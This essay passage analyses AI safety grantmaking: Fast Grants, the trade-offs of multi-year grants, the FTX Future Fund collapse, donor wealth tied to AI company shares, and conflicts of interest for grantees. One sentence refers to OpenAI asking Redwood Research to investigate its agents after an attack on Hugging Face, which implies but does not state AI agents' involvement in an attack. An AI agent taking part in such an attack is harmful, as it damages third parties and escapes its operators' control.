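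When the founders later surveyed the winners, 64 percent said the work would not have happened without the grant. Another 32 percent said the grant had sped up their work by a few months. One funded team, at Yale, showed that saliva tests for the virus could work as well as nasal swabs. The team had not been able to get money in time from Yale's school of public health.

The survey has the same weakness as the surveys of MacKenzie Scott's grantees, since only recipients answered, and the founders did not report how many answered. The founders thought it quite possible that most of the winners would have found the money eventually. Their best guess was that some important work happened about six months sooner, and they acknowledged that Fast Grants did not speed up the vaccines.

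Esmée Fairbairn Foundation's *A fast response to COVID* describes a similar survey, in which the British foundation received 396 responses about its emergency grants. The charities were especially positive about how much the foundation trusted them and let them decide how to spend the money.

Neither survey shows whether quick reviewers choose well. The founders of Fast Grants doubted that more time would have changed many of their decisions, but they could have tested this by having a second group review a sample of the applications slowly. They also did not think 48 hours would be right in all circumstances.

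Fast Grants had an easier job than AI safety funders do, because it accepted only scientists who already ran a laboratory or research programme and were already working on COVID-19. A university had therefore hired them and presumably checked their credentials. A large share of the money went to people at the top 20 universities, though reviewers did not formally consider where applicants worked. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind invites people to found new AI safety organisations that have no past work for reviewers to judge. *Open Thread 451* says the project offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation.

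The pandemic also showed that faster funding may not produce much faster research. Fast Grants paid for several trials of existing drugs, but very few took place, typically because university ethics boards and other offices were slow to approve them. An AI safety team might get its money in 12 days and then wait months for visas or for access to an AI company's models. Once a funder can decide within a few weeks, helping grantees with those delays may do more good than deciding even faster.

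### One year or three?

A funder that decides quickly still has to choose how long to pay. Suppose a team costs $3 million a year, and there is a 40 percent chance that a new AI model or discovery will make its research direction obsolete after the first year. If the funder has promised three years of support for that direction, it would then waste the last $6 million, so the average waste is $2.4 million. A funder that renews the grant each year could stop after the first year if the direction became obsolete and spend the money on something else.

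Yearly renewal makes jobs insecure, so staff spend time looking for other work and some good candidates will not join. Suppose this insecurity reduces everything the team produces by the same percentage. Under yearly renewal, the team receives an average of $6.6 million, and the other $2.4 million funds equally useful work elsewhere. A three-year promise also buys an average of $6.6 million worth of useful work from the team, but funds nothing elsewhere. Yearly renewal is therefore better unless insecurity destroys more than $2.4 million worth of the team's work, or about 36 percent.

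The table shows how the answer changes with the chance that the direction becomes obsolete.

| Chance of being obsolete after one year | Average waste if the funder promises three years | Yearly renewal is better if insecurity cuts output by less than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.6 million | 7% |
| 20% | $1.2 million | 15% |
| 40% | $2.4 million | 36% |
| 60% | $3.6 million | 67% |

These figures assume that the team has to continue with its obsolete plan, which makes short grants look better in a field that changes as quickly as AI safety. If the team is allowed to change direction, and its new work is three-quarters as useful as the best alternative the funder could find, the average waste falls from $2.4 million to $0.6 million. Yearly renewal is then better only if insecurity cuts output by less than about 9 percent. If the new work is half as useful as the alternative, the waste is $1.2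 million and the limit is about 18 percent. In a fast-changing field, the case for promising several years of money is therefore much stronger if the money is core support.

*ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* describes a team that changed direction completely. With money from the FTX Future Fund, the team developed a way of analysing complex trials and showed it to drug regulators in the United States and Europe. After OpenAI released GPT-4, the team decided that powerful AI might arrive sooner than it had thought. It switched to AI safety, renamed itself Confirm Labs and studied how AI models work and how to attack them. Two members later worked on research into the inner workings of models at Anthropic. A grant for the original method alone would have discouraged the switch, though a funder who cared mainly about medicine might have preferred the team to continue its original work.

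Nobody has measured how much insecurity reduces the output of AI safety teams, and most of the professors in Myers and Tham's survey had safer jobs than AI safety researchers do. If a researcher spends two months a year applying for money and looking for other jobs, the loss is about 17 percent. It could be larger, since 57 percent of the scientists in the Fast Grants survey said they spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications. By the table's figures, a loss of 25 percent would justify a three-year promise if the chance of becoming obsolete were 20 percent, but not if it were 40 percent and the team had to stick to its plan.

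The calculation also assumes that the funder notices immediately when a direction becomes obsolete. If it notices only half the time, yearly renewal saves $1.2 million instead of $2.4 million. Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient Giving can't investigate every grantee's new plans every few months, so many annual reviews would probably be brief. If the funder guaranteed a year's notice, it would halve the average waste to $1.2 million, because it would still pay for the second year if the direction became obsolete, but not for the third.

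### The FTX Future Fund

A three-year funding promise is worth little if the donor can't keep it. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 to support work on the long-term future, including AI safety. The fund planned to give at least $100 million that year and possibly much more. It answered most applicants to its open call within weeks and gave more than 100 people budgets to make grants of their own. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million in more than 260 grants and investments.

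In November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money. FTX could not pay them, because it had let a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned use billions of dollars of their deposits. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of the grants it had committed to. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Bankman-Fried was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud.

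Some researchers had already hired people or left jobs because they expected the money. Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for help, but it also raised its standards for new grants because less money was now available for the same amount of work. The collapse therefore hurt organisations that had never applied to FTX.

FTX's new managers asked grantees that had already been paid to return the money, and said they might sue. When an American company goes bankrupt, those managing its remaining assets can try to recover gifts it made in the previous two years, or longer under some state laws, to repay its creditors. Charities are especially vulnerable because, unlike suppliers or landlords, they gave the company nothing of equal value in return. Effective Ventures, the parent organisation of several effective altruism charities, agreed to pay $26.8 million, the full amount it had received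 from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, chose to return its $1.25 million because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors.

If the Future Fund had spent a year reviewing each application, its donor would still have committed fraud, and grantees would have received less. But its speed meant that many new projects came to depend on one donor within nine months, before anyone knew how reliable he was.

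Grantees can partly protect themselves by asking whether the money for later years is already in a charity's bank account. If it isn't, they should treat it as uncertain and be especially careful about signing a three-year lease that depends on it. This protects them against a donor who runs short of money, but not fully against fraud, because a bankruptcy court may still try to recover a gift that a charity has already received.

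### Money from AI company shares

Many of the field's future donors hold most of their wealth in AI companies. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, valuing it at about $1.5 trillion. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the shares ended their first day 17 percent higher, even though the technology-heavy Nasdaq had fallen more than 11 percent since early October.

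Anthropic's seven founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their shares. An Associated Press report carried by WFTV valued this pledge at $112 billion at the offer price. A month earlier, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the company's last private valuation and noted that Anthropic's official filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable. Based on the offer-price figures, every $100 billion change in Anthropic's value would change the pledge's value by about $7.5 billion.

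Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees could also become large donors, and the company matches the shares they donate with shares of its own. But many can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones did.

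According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company itself also plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approve. Those shares would be worth about $75 billion at the offer price. The board can add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or give money directly to particular groups of people, and Anthropic says it could address AI's effects on workers, among other problems. It is unclear how much would go to safety research outside the company.

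The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is also mostly in one company, which has not yet sold shares to the public. *ai safety funder bulletin*, a guide for grant seekers, estimates that the foundation will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, after giving nothing in 2025. The guide's estimates for all funders in 2026 total about $1.8 billion, with about a seventh coming from the foundation and more than half from Coefficient Giving. AI safety therefore still depends more on money from Moskovitz and Tuna than on money from the AI companies' own foundations and staff.

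These fortunes are not entirely separate, however. Tallinn, the main donor to SFF, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. In late 2025, the Anthropic stake that Moskovitz and Tuna moved to a nonprofit was a small part of what they could give, but Anthropic's value has risen a great deal since. Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn both have a lot of money invested in AI (Chen 2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*).

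Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) describes a study by the bank Truist of 32 of the largest listings ever. Shares in more than half of the companies lost at least 50 percent at some point in the first year. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), prospective buyers thought in early October that Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion, but by November, before it listed, some were considering $1.1 trillion.

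Chen asked several people how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One said Claude had put the chance at 10 percent and they would have guessed higher. These are rough guesses, but even a 10 percent chance is high enough for a grantee to plan for. A laboratory might spend $10 million a year and get $7 million of it from people who hold AI shares. If the shares fell 80 percent and the donors cut their gifts in proportion, the laboratory would lose $5.6 million a year, more than half its budget.

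Coefficient Giving's current growth could make a crash more painful. It is helping organisations expand partly so that they can use new donors' money later, though it says the amount and timing of that money are unclear. If the money never comes, Coefficient Giving may have to choose between supporting a much larger field alone and letting some of its grantees lay off people they have just hired.

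One of the people Chen asked thought a crash might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be less valuable in a world where it happened. If the crash came because AI progress had stalled, researchers would have more time to find solutions. But Anthropic's shares could also collapse because a competitor overtook it or, in Chen's example, because the government shut it down in favour of a rival. AI could then keep advancing while safety groups lost their funding, just as the internet kept growing after internet companies' shares collapsed in 2000.

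Donors can reduce this risk by selling some shares as soon as they are allowed to and putting the proceeds in a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them a tax deduction now and lets them recommend grants from it later. They would give up any later rise in the price of those shares. They might want to keep some shares, because these would probably be worth most if AI advanced quickly, when money for safety could be most useful. A sensible rule would be to hold enough cash to cover the grants they have already promised and take risks only with the rest.

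### Grantees that investigate their donors' companies

AI safety groups increasingly examine the companies that their donors own or work for. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked Redwood Research to help investigate its agents, and Stan pointed out that Redwood was relying on a large grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's main donors had invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, though they had already given up any personal profit from it. There is no sign that this affected Redwood's findings, but the case shows how hard it may become to find an investigator whose funding isn't connected to any AI company.

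Suppose a group that gets most of its money from Anthropic's employees discovers a serious fault in Claude just before those employees are allowed to sell their shares. Publishing could cost its donors a lot of money and reduce the group's next grant. The group might also find it easier to publish bad news about OpenAI. Even if it treated both companies fairly, outsiders would have trouble telling whether a mild report meant the model was safe or the investigators were holding back.

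Some of these donors would probably welcome the criticism, since Anthropic's founders started the company because they were worried about safety. A grantee should worry more about taking money from Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund. The company will own the fund completely, so a grantee investigating Anthropic would be investigating its own funder, rather than a company in which its funder holds shares.

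Long grants give a group some protection when it publishes a damaging report. With three years' money already in its own account, it can publish without risking next month's salaries, whereas on yearly renewal it might soon lose its funding. The example of the $3 million team leaves out this benefit, which matters most for organisations that test AI companies' products. Donors can also give through a fund whose staff choose the grantees, and agree in writing not to see results before publication.

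Having several donors helps less if they all own shares in the same company. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare nonprofit, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. But ten donors with Anthropic shares could all have to cut their grants in the same month, and might all dislike the same report. A safety group that wants to avoid a repeat of FTX should ask both how many donors it has and where their money comes from.
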